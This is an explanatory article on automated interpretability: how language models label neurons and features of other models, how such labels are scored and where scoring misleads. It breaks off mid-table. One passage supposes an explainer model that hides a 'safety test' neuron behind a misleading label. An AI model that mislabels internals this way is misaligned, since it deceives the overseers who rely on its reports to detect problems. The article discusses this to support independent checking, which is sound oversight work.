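# Should stronger AI models be trusted to explain the internals of weaker ones?

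## What does it mean for one model to explain another?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Engineers design the training procedure that sets these numbers, but they do not decide what the network learns. A finished model may translate Polish or invent a legal citation, and nobody can tell how it does either by reading its parameters. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its mechanistic branch examines the numbers that a network computes between input and output to work out what they stand for.

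Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work. One model receives evidence about the internals of another and describes in ordinary English what some part of it does. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe the parts of GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. The explaining model is usually the stronger one, and whether that makes its explanations more trustworthy depends first on what there is to explain.

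### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to a token's list and leaves the rest in place. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum, which in simplified form is:

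residual stream after layer *n* = input list + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

Each pair of brackets holds what one layer contributed through its attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out, the total is a plain sum, so a researcher can examine each term's contribution separately.

Attention heads move information from one token to another, while MLPs work on one token at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer then combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

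An MLP layer usually consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron reads the residual stream at one token and produces a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is large.

A neuron might fire on the names of US states. In "She left Ohio for Paris", its activation might be 8 at "Ohio" and close to 0 everywhere else, and its output might make words like "governor" and "senator" likelier to follow. A description of what activates the neuron need not cover how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a real case from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One of its neurons promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper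 and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention John.

Real neurons can also be messier than the imaginary one. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports a neuron for Colorado that also responds, rarely, to tornadoes. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Much of the field therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that seems to represent one concept, where a direction is a fixed set of proportions across many neurons. If the imaginary state neuron also fired on chemical elements, some mixture of it with other neurons might still track only states, and that mixture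 would be the feature.

Researchers usually find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list in which typically under 1% of the entries are non-zero (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*). It then rebuilds the original list from those few entries, and training rewards it for making an accurate copy from few entries. Each entry in the longer list is one feature. *DECODE* gives the examples of a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which captures mathematics, and one that responds to "freind" and "recieve", which captures misspelling.

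Some researchers now doubt that this detour was necessary. Nick Cammarata, who started the 2023 neuron project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was unpersuaded. He thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both men could be right, because naming a neuron's main job is different from knowing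 how millions of neurons together arrive at an answer. The dispute still matters for explainers because a label on a neuron describes part of the network itself, while a label on an autoencoder's feature describes part of an approximation to it.

A circuit is a set of connected components, usually attention heads and MLP layers, that jointly carry out one task. For example, given the prompt "The capital of Texas is", one head might move "Texas" to the last position, and an MLP layer there might turn the pair "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin". The circuit would be those two components and the link between them.

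That story about Texas is only a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the network. The crudest test is ablation, in which the researcher switches off a part and checks what the network does worse without it. If ablating the state neuron worsens the model's predictions after state names but not in other text, the neuron matters for states. A finer test is activation patching. The researcher records the head's activation on "The capital of Texas is", then runs the model on "The capital of Ohio is" with the recorded activation substituted for the head's own. If the answer shifts from "Columbus" towards "Austin", the head carries the identity of the state. If nothing changes, the guess about the head was probably wrong, although a second head doing the same job could also mask the effect.

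### Subject, explainer and judge

The subject model is the network under study, the explainer is the model that writes the explanation, and the judge is a model that scores it. In the 2023 study, GPT-2 was the subject, and GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and helped score them. The same model often serves as both explainer and judge. Kim and colleagues call the result a self-referential loop, because language models both produce and evaluate the explanations, and most features have no ground truth (an independently known right answer) that could expose an error the explainer and judge share.

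An explainer can work in one pass or as an agent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares the two on circuits. In the one-pass version, the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments, including patching with ten randomly chosen alternative prompts. They gave all the results to Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, which described the role of each component. In the agent version, a model investigates each component itself. An agent that suspected that the state neuron responds to place names in general could test it on "Bavaria" and "Ontario", while a one-pass explainer can use only the sentences it was given.

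Some explanations also involve larger claims than others. The smallest is a label for one neuron or feature, such as "names of US states". Describing the role of a circuit component is a larger claim, because "carries the state's name to the last token" is about cause and effect. A third kind of explanation describes a model's activations at a single moment. An activation verbalizer is a model trained to turn another model's activations directly into text. Given the activations at the word "is", it might write "a question about a state capital, with a city name to follow". The interpretability platform Neuronpedia hosts one such system, Natural Language Autoencoders, and advertises it as a way to translate "a model's internal thoughts into text".

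The most ambitious explanation is a report on a whole model, such as a finding that someone trained it to favour Texan companies and hide that it does so. Such a report can draw on labels. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. A few new sentences can expose a wrong label on the state neuron, but a report on a whole model takes far more checking because it depends on many labels and on the inferences between them.

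### Why people hand the work to models

GPT-2 XL, the version that Bills and colleagues studied, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. If a person needed one hour to study a neuron's strongest activations, test a few alternatives and write a sentence, the whole model would take about 150 years at 2,000 working hours a year. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers were willing to spend "thousands of hours" tracing every neuron and its connections. At one hour per neuron, that would cover only a small fraction of GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by present standards. Frontier models now exceed a trillion parameters, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

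Explaining features instead of neurons does not reduce the work. According to Kim and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has 16,384 to 262,144 features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built the automated pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* because some dictionaries have millions. A model can do this work cheaply; if each explanation cost ten cents, explaining all 307,200 neurons would cost about $31,000.

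This is a good reason to let models write the explanations, but not a reason to believe them. There are also too many explanations for people to check by hand. Kim and colleagues report that studies of sparse autoencoders typically inspect around a hundred features manually, and some projects now check fewer. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of the model Qwen3-8B up and down, asked the model "Who are you?" each time, and had Claude Haiku 5.5 sort the 884,736 replies. It states that no human has checked the labels.

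### What "stronger" can mean

When OpenAI announced the 2023 study, it expected that as models became more intelligent "we will find better explanations". An explainer can be stronger than its subject in several ways, but OpenAI's forecast treated strength as a single quantity.

An explainer can be stronger than its subject in several ways. It can be larger. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) cites an estimate of about 1.75 trillion for GPT-4, more than a thousand times as many. It can be more capable in general, which doesn't always follow from size, since a recent small model often outperforms an older large one. It can also have better tools. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that explains parts of image models. MAIA runs on a general-purpose model, GPT-4V, but it can call up the images that most activate a neuron,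 generate new ones, edit them and measure the neuron's response. Researchers can also train an explainer for the job, as they do with activation verbalizers. Such an explainer need not be larger or more capable than its subject. In one approach that Barez and colleagues survey, it is the subject model itself after further training.

An explainer can have one of these advantages without the others. Bigger explainers did score higher in the 2023 study, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Tools also seem to help. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that their agent, which proposes competing hypotheses and tests them with targeted prompts, improved on labels written in one pass. Small models can use tools too. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's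 small models, wrote all the explanations, using tools that let it intervene on a feature and observe the effect. General capability alone probably doesn't determine how good an explanation is. GPT-4 saw snippets of text with a number attached to each token, and skill at law or physics is of limited use if the snippets don't include the case that would separate "US states" from "places in America".

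### Ability, checkability and honesty

Whether to trust an explainer depends partly on whether it can find the right answer. If every snippet it receives happens to mention a southern state, even an honest explainer may wrongly write "the American South." Kim and colleagues note that different explainers often give contradictory explanations of the same feature, which means at least one of them is wrong. There may also be no right answer in English. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that humans have no words for.

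A label can be true but too vague to test. The label "Names of US states" predicts a high activation on "Vermont" and a low one on "Bavaria", and a researcher can test both predictions within seconds. But "Geographical and political context" is compatible with almost any result.

An explainer's honesty is also separate from its ability. An explainer could work out that a neuron fires when a text looks like a safety test, but label it "exam questions and quizzes". The label would survive a casual check, because many safety tests do look like quizzes. Making the explainer more able would not solve this, since it could then choose a more convincing false label. Thorough checking helps because people can test the label against the network without relying on the explainer's good faith.

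A weaker subject model is easier to explain because it has fewer parts, its concepts are more likely to be ones that the explainer and the human reader share, and experiments on it cost less. The 2023 results fit this. Atkinson and Feucht's summary says that explanation scores plummeted as the subject model grew, and OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models may be harder to explain. But models as weak as GPT-2 pose little danger, and OpenAI's stated aim was to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems before and after deployment. The strongest model has no stronger model to explain it, so an account of its internals has to come from a weaker model, a copy of the model itself, or a chain in which each model helps to explain the next stronger one.

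## How can an explanation be checked against the network it describes?

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to someone who has seen a few examples, and faithful if it describes what the network computes. "The American South" is a plausible label for the state neuron, but a passage about Ohio shows that it is not faithful. Researchers therefore test an explanation by using it to predict the network's behaviour. How strongly a correct prediction supports the explanation depends on which cases they try and whether they only observe the network or also change it.

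### The simulation score

Bills and colleagues scored their explanations by simulation. They gave GPT-4 an explanation and a piece of text, but not the neuron's activations, and had it predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here *a* is the real activation at a token, *p* is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they are no use as a guide. The scale of the predictions does not matter, so a judge that predicts double the real activation everywhere still scores 1.

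Take the state neuron and a ten-token sentence, with invented numbers:

| | She | left | Ohio | for | Paris | and | later | moved | to | Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "names of US states" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "names of places" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

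The real activations average 1.4, and the predictions from "names of US states" average 2. The top of the fraction is 112 and the bottom is √(80.4 × 160), or about 113.4, so the score is 0.99. The score is just below 1 because the judge predicted the same value for Ohio and Vermont. "Names of places" leads the judge to wrongly predict a high activation on "Paris", but it still scores 98 / √(80.4 × 210), or about 0.75, which is fairly high for a wrong explanation. If the sentence were "She left Ohio for good and later moved to Vermont", both explanations would lead to the same predictions and score 0.99.

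So the score can show that an explanation is too broad only if the text contains a near miss such as "Paris". Bills and colleagues used ten excerpts per neuron, five in which it fired most strongly and five chosen at random. Random excerpts seldom contain the right near miss. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, points out that simulation therefore favours recall (the share of actual activations that an explanation covers) over precision (the share of predicted activations that occur). If a neuron fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a judge can predict an activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

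Because the test mixes active and inactive excerpts, much of the available credit comes from telling the two apart, which takes a much vaguer explanation than predicting the right token does. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows this with 400 neurons from the OpenAI data. It compares GPT-4's predictions with a baseline that assigns every token in an excerpt that excerpt's true average activation. The baseline cannot distinguish tokens within an excerpt, yet its average score was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. It is not usable in practice because it requires the real activations.

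As a control, Chen also shuffled the explanations so that each feature got another feature's label. On text cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev averaged 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, across 49 features of GPT-2's smallest version. The judge was clearly using the explanations, but outscoring a shuffled label is an easy test, and the label "names of places" would also pass it comfortably.

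### Cheaper scores

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost at least $3,600 with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as judge. They proposed asking the judge for a yes or no answer instead. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is zero almost everywhere, so an explanation mostly has to predict whether the feature is active.

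In detection, the judge reads the explanation and a whole passage and decides whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the explanation. If the explanation is "names of US states" and the passage is "She left Ohio for Paris", the judge should answer yes in detection. In fuzzing, it should answer yes if "Ohio" is marked and no if "Paris" is marked. For the same 100,000 features, detection would cost $588 and fuzzing $676.

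Paulo and colleagues also tried two less direct methods. Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation helps a language model predict the words of activating passages. Embedding scoring converts the explanation and the passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features. They compared all the methods on 800 explanations, and had people rate 81 explanations against passages of text. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that two methods put the explanations in the same order.

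| Method | What a high score can hide | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | False predictions on near misses that the text lacks | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | A label with the right tokens but the wrong contexts | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | A label with the right contexts but the wrong tokens | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | A label that matches only the general topic | 0.28 | 0.32 |
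| Surprisal | A label that matches only the general topic | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Individual features show why the methods disagree. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, fires mostly on the word "is". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could see that a marked "is" fitted the label, but verbs like that are so common that it could not tell which passages would activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked web address is much easier than predicting which parts of it activate the feature.

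Agreement with human ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because people asked how well an explanation fits a passage are judging something close to plausibility. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that if raters see only inputs on which a neuron fires strongly, their ratings measure only recall, meaning how many of those inputs the explanation covers. An explanation that is too broad, such as "names of places" for a neuron that fires on only some place names, would therefore get full marks.

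The choice of non-activating passages also matters. Most projects pick them at random. Paulo and colleagues warn that a given word rarely appears in random passages, so these passages cannot show whether a feature responds to the word in general or only in one context. They suggest taking harder cases from passages that activate a similar feature. For the state neuron, those might be passages about Bavaria or Ontario.

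Even the formatting of a test can reveal the answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for the smallest version of GPT-2. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in the others. A rule that counted marks without using the explanation reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that served as judges. The rule depended on information about how many marks the non-activating passages carried, but a version without that information still reached 0.905.

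The judges do not seem to have counted marks. When Chen gave both groups of passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, while Llama 3.1 70B's score barely changed. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 means little by itself if a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher, and Chen recommends that researchers publish the best such rule's score next to their own.

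Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two models repeatedly while varying the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. Detection gave the most stable scores. Fuzzing scores changed even when the researchers only paraphrased an explanation, which should not affect the score.

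The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one random draw from a corpus overlapped with the top ten in another draw from the same corpus about as much as chance would produce. Average scores held fairly steady, so an average over hundreds of labels is much more reliable than the score of any single label. This is a problem for auditors, who usually want to know whether one particular label is right.

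### What rare activation does to a good score

Paulo and colleagues tested their explanations on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. In ordinary text, activating passages are much rarer than non-activating ones, so an explanation that does well on a balanced test can still be wrong most of the times it predicts that the feature will activate.

Suppose that a neuron fires on 0.5% of passages, and that a description of it flags 95% of the passages on which the neuron fires (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of the rest (its specificity). Out of 100,000 passages, the neuron fires on 500, and the description flags 475 of those. It also flags 5% of the other 99,500, which is 4,975. The description is therefore right in 475 of the 5,450 cases it flags, or about 9%. On a test where the neuron fires on half the passages, 95% of its flags would be right.

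The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) applies it to software that detects AI-written essays. If 1% of essays come from an AI, a detector with the same 95% figures is right in about 16% of the cases it flags. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are rarer still, active in less than 0.1% of the data. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the description's flags would be right. Even for the neuron that fires on 0.5% of passages, the description would need a specificity of about 99.5% to get half its flags right.

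How much this matters depends on how someone uses the label. An auditor will usually be wrong to infer from a passage about a safety test that the "safety tests" neuron is firing, but usually right to infer from the neuron firing that the passage is about a safety test. However, a broad enough label can make the second inference reliable without explaining anything. For example, "English text" would be true of nearly every passage that activates the neuron.

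A good measure should penalise labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by deliberately spoiling correct explanations. In one test, they kept all the correct cases and added about as many wrong ones at random, much as if "dogs" had become "animals". Ordinary correlation on a representative sample fell noticeably for 99.9% of neurons. Correlation on a mixture of the strongest and random inputs, which is how Bills and colleagues sampled their text, fell noticeably for only 60%, and balanced accuracy for 54%.

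Rarity explains most of these failures. If a neuron fires on 0.5% of passages and its description wrongly covers another 0.5%, half of the description's flags are wrong, but its balanced accuracy drops only from 100% to about 99.75%. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing half of the correct cases. Five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including ordinary correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number.

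### Explanations as claims that can be false

Later in 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on every string the explanation covers and on nothing else. For example, the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003" is false if the neuron doesn't fire on "2001" or if it fires on "pizza".

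The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the best 0.6% of all explanations. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and wrote a sentence around each, to test whether the neuron fired when it should. To find activations that the explanation had missed, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fitted the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

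For explanations that were supposed to be the good ones, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. About a third of the strings that fitted an explanation did not activate its neuron, and about half of the strings that did activate it fell outside the explanation. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations still did better than random pairings of neurons and explanations, which had an F1 score of zero.

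The simulation score was also a poor guide to which of the 300 explanations were best; its correlation with F1 was only 0.1. This may be partly because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Huang and colleagues also gave a more basic reason. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation covers "2000" and "2001", half of what the explanation covers is wrong. But ten excerpts will hardly ever include "2001", so the simulation score can still be perfect.

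Some of the explanations were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, so an activation on "mozzarella" counts neither for the explanation nor against it. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their test sentences, so their error rates do not account for vagueness. They suggested that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations.

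### Changing the network

Even a label that passes all these tests may not describe the neuron's effect on the output. Bills and colleagues gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Its activation might lead later layers to predict a capital letter at the start of the next word, or it might help them count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit both cases equally well, and every score based on activations would be the same. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

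Huang and colleagues checked explanations of neurons with activation patching. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performed perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". While the model processed that prompt, they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The researchers applied the method to groups of neurons with similar labels, covering numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. These concepts accounted for about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For comparison, they patched random neurons and neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words.

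On most tasks, patching neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as patching random ones. The neurons chosen this way for numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because they tracked the relevant words. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the predicted answer.

The comparison group suggests that the labels were partly at fault for these failures. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but the explanations mostly did not point to those neurons. Another possible cause is that GPT-2 spreads the idea of a year over hundreds of neurons, in which case no label for a single neuron could pass. These results describe GPT-4's explanations in 2023, and newer explainers may perform differently. But whichever model writes the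 label, predicting a neuron's activations is not the same as knowing its effect.

Paulo and colleagues instead explained features through their effects. In intervention scoring, the researchers alter a feature while the subject model writes, then measure how much more likely the judge rates the explanation after reading the altered text than after reading the normal text. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can force the model to produce the same few words, which are trivial to describe.

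One Gemma feature makes the model write words connected with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low score on a text-based test may therefore mean that the explainer described the feature's inputs when it should have described its outputs.

### Networks with known answers

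An intervention can refute an explanation, but it cannot show that no better explanation exists. To compare an explanation with the correct one, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. One way to get such a network is to write a program and then build a network that implements it.

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that work on one token at a time correspond to MLP layers, and those that collect information from other tokens correspond to attention heads. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts RASP programs into a transformer's parameters without training. The compiler works out which values each step of the program can take and builds an MLP or attention head for each step from hand-designed parts. It then arranges these in layers so that every step comes after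 the ones it depends on.

One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "x a c x", it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer first writes a 1 wherever the token is "x" and a 0 elsewhere, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages those numbers over the current position and all earlier ones. If an explainer claims that the head looks for the most recent "x", the program shows that the claim is wrong. The program provides full ground truth because the network contains only what the compiler put there.

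Compiled transformers also differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled transformer's parameters and activations are zero, and that each concept has its own reserved space, whereas concepts in ordinary networks overlap. An explainer could do well on compiled networks by relying on features that trained networks lack. InterpBench therefore consists of 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on RASP programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2.

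The training relies on patching. The researchers run the program on one input and replace an intermediate result with its value from another input. They make the matching replacement in the network and train it to give the same output as the program. They also patch the components that should play no part in the task, and penalise the network if its output changes. When they left out this last step, some components outside the intended circuit affected the output. The finished networks have parameters much more like those of ordinarily trained networks, and on the tasks the researchers compared, they also responded to ablation more like them.

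Research on circuits often uses "faithful" in a narrower sense. Gupta and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network still performs its task after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. RASP programs have proved useful as a benchmark for this kind of faithfulness, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). But a researcher could identify the right components and still describe them wrongly. InterpBench supplies circuits without descriptions in words. Khan, Kohli and colleagues later wrote descriptions for 84 of them to test agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). They left out the well-known circuit from GPT-2 because an explainer is more likely to have read the answer for it than for an obscure circuit.

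FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, tests a narrower skill. The explainer chooses inputs, sees what a hidden function returns for each, and has to describe the function. It must design good experiments and draw sound conclusions from them, but it does not have to trace how components work together inside a transformer. Gupta and colleagues consider FIND's functions about as simple as their own networks.

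If an explainer cannot recognise a component that calculates a running fraction, there is little reason to believe its account of a frontier model. Success is harder to interpret, because the 84 circuits average fewer than two components each and someone has already located those components for the explainer. Each network performs a single task, so it has few concepts to store and little need for them to overlap. Every component can also be described briefly in English, because it carries out a step in a program that somebody wrote. A component in a large language model may contribute to many tasks, perhaps including some that nobody has thought to test.

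Some naturally trained neurons have known roles. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each category, and training makes the "dog" neuron respond to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to test which measures reliably rank correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation scored highest at 0.88, while correlation on a mixture of random inputs and those that activate the neuron most strongly scored 0.66. This supports using the better measures on natural networks, but the correct explanation is known only for neurons whose role the designers chose.

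Deeper inside a natural network, the best available reference is usually another team's analysis. If an agent disagrees with that analysis, either could be wrong. Khan and colleagues had to rely on such a reference when they tested their agent on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. Researchers can also train a hidden habit into a large model. They then know what the model has learned to do, but not which neurons do it.

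## How well do strong models describe neurons?

In 2023, GPT-4 described most of GPT-2's neurons badly. By November 2026, agents were describing neurons in a far larger model well enough for a judge to predict many of the neurons' strong activations. But researchers also changed the subject model, the tools and the tests between those dates, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from stronger explainers.

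### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2

Bills and colleagues described and scored each neuron in three steps. They first showed GPT-4 excerpts on which the neuron fired strongly, with each token's activation rated from 0 to 10, and asked for a short description. They then simulated the neuron from that description. Finally, they compared the simulation with the neuron's real activations to get the simulation score.

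GPT-4's descriptions of neurons were too broad. For example, it described a neuron that fired on passages about Marvel's superheroes as "references to movies, characters, and entertainment". That description fits those passages, but it would fit a review of *Casablanca* just as well.

OpenAI announced that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. About 1.7% of neurons reached 0.7 on the team's usual mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts, but only about 0.2% did on random excerpts alone.

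The team also paid people to write descriptions. These scored higher than GPT-4's but still poorly, so GPT-4's limits cannot fully explain the low scores. Either many of the neurons had no good short description, or both people and GPT-4 saw too little evidence to find one.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the explainer but kept the subject model and scoring method the same. Average scores rose with the explainer's capability. This is better evidence about the effect of explainer strength than any comparison between 2023 and 2026, because only the explainer changed. It shows that stronger explainers helped, but not that weak explainers were the main obstacle to higher scores. In the sample of 400 neurons that Chen later re-examined, GPT-4's average score was only 0.160.

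Bills and colleagues found two other ways to raise scores without a stronger explainer. They had GPT-4 suggest counterexamples to its own description of a neuron, then revise the description based on how the neuron responded. They also trained models with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, and the neurons in these models were easier to describe.

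### What agents could do by 2026

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Agents described the model's neurons in ordinary English after running experiments on them.

The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and they sorted these patterns into groups called modes. If one set of earlier neurons made the state neuron fire on "Ohio" and a quite different set made it fire on "helium", it would probably have two modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

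Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving them to a judge. In the detection test, the judge read a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

Random text makes the test easier, so a wrong label can still score well. Suppose half of the passages in a test activate the state neuron, half are random, and 5% of the random ones mention a place. A judge using the wrong label "names of places" would correctly classify every activating passage and 95% of the random ones, for an accuracy of 97.5%. Accuracy of 95% is also weak evidence of how often the judge's positive predictions would be right in ordinary text, where a typical neuron rarely fires.

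The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague label. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. Then, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, they supplied activations that the judge had predicted from the description and measured how much the model recovered. The simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if ablation added 10 units of error and only 8 were recoverable, the simulation would have removed about 5.8.

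This test improves on the 2023 simulation score because a wrong prediction lowers the judge's score only where the model depends on the neuron. It also gives some protection against plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interpretability methods can produce such explanations for networks with random parameters. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A neuron in a random network might happen to fire on "Ohio", and a description of it could pass the detection test. But an untrained network predicts no better than chance, so ablating the neuron would do no damage for the description to repair.

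A description can pass the simulation test without mentioning how the neuron affects the output, because the judge only has to predict the neuron's activation. The network then produces the effect itself.

Finally, the judge wrote new text from the descriptions, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (about 80,000 novels). A description that allows this must identify something that drives the neuron, but it may be incomplete. For example, if a neuron responded to both US states and chemical elements, a description that mentioned only states would pass this test, because text full of state names would make the neuron fire strongly.

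Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions become more precise as activations get stronger. The 73% figure applies to these extremes, so it doesn't measure how much of a neuron's whole behaviour a description captures.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in recent models can activate strongly in both directions, often on different kinds of text, so Cammarata counts the two poles separately. GPT-2's activations barely go below zero, so the distinction hardly came up in 2023.

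Cammarata contrasts his estimate with the 1.7% from 2023, but the two numbers come from very different procedures.

| | Bills and colleagues (2023) | Cammarata (October 2026) | Tigges and colleagues (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
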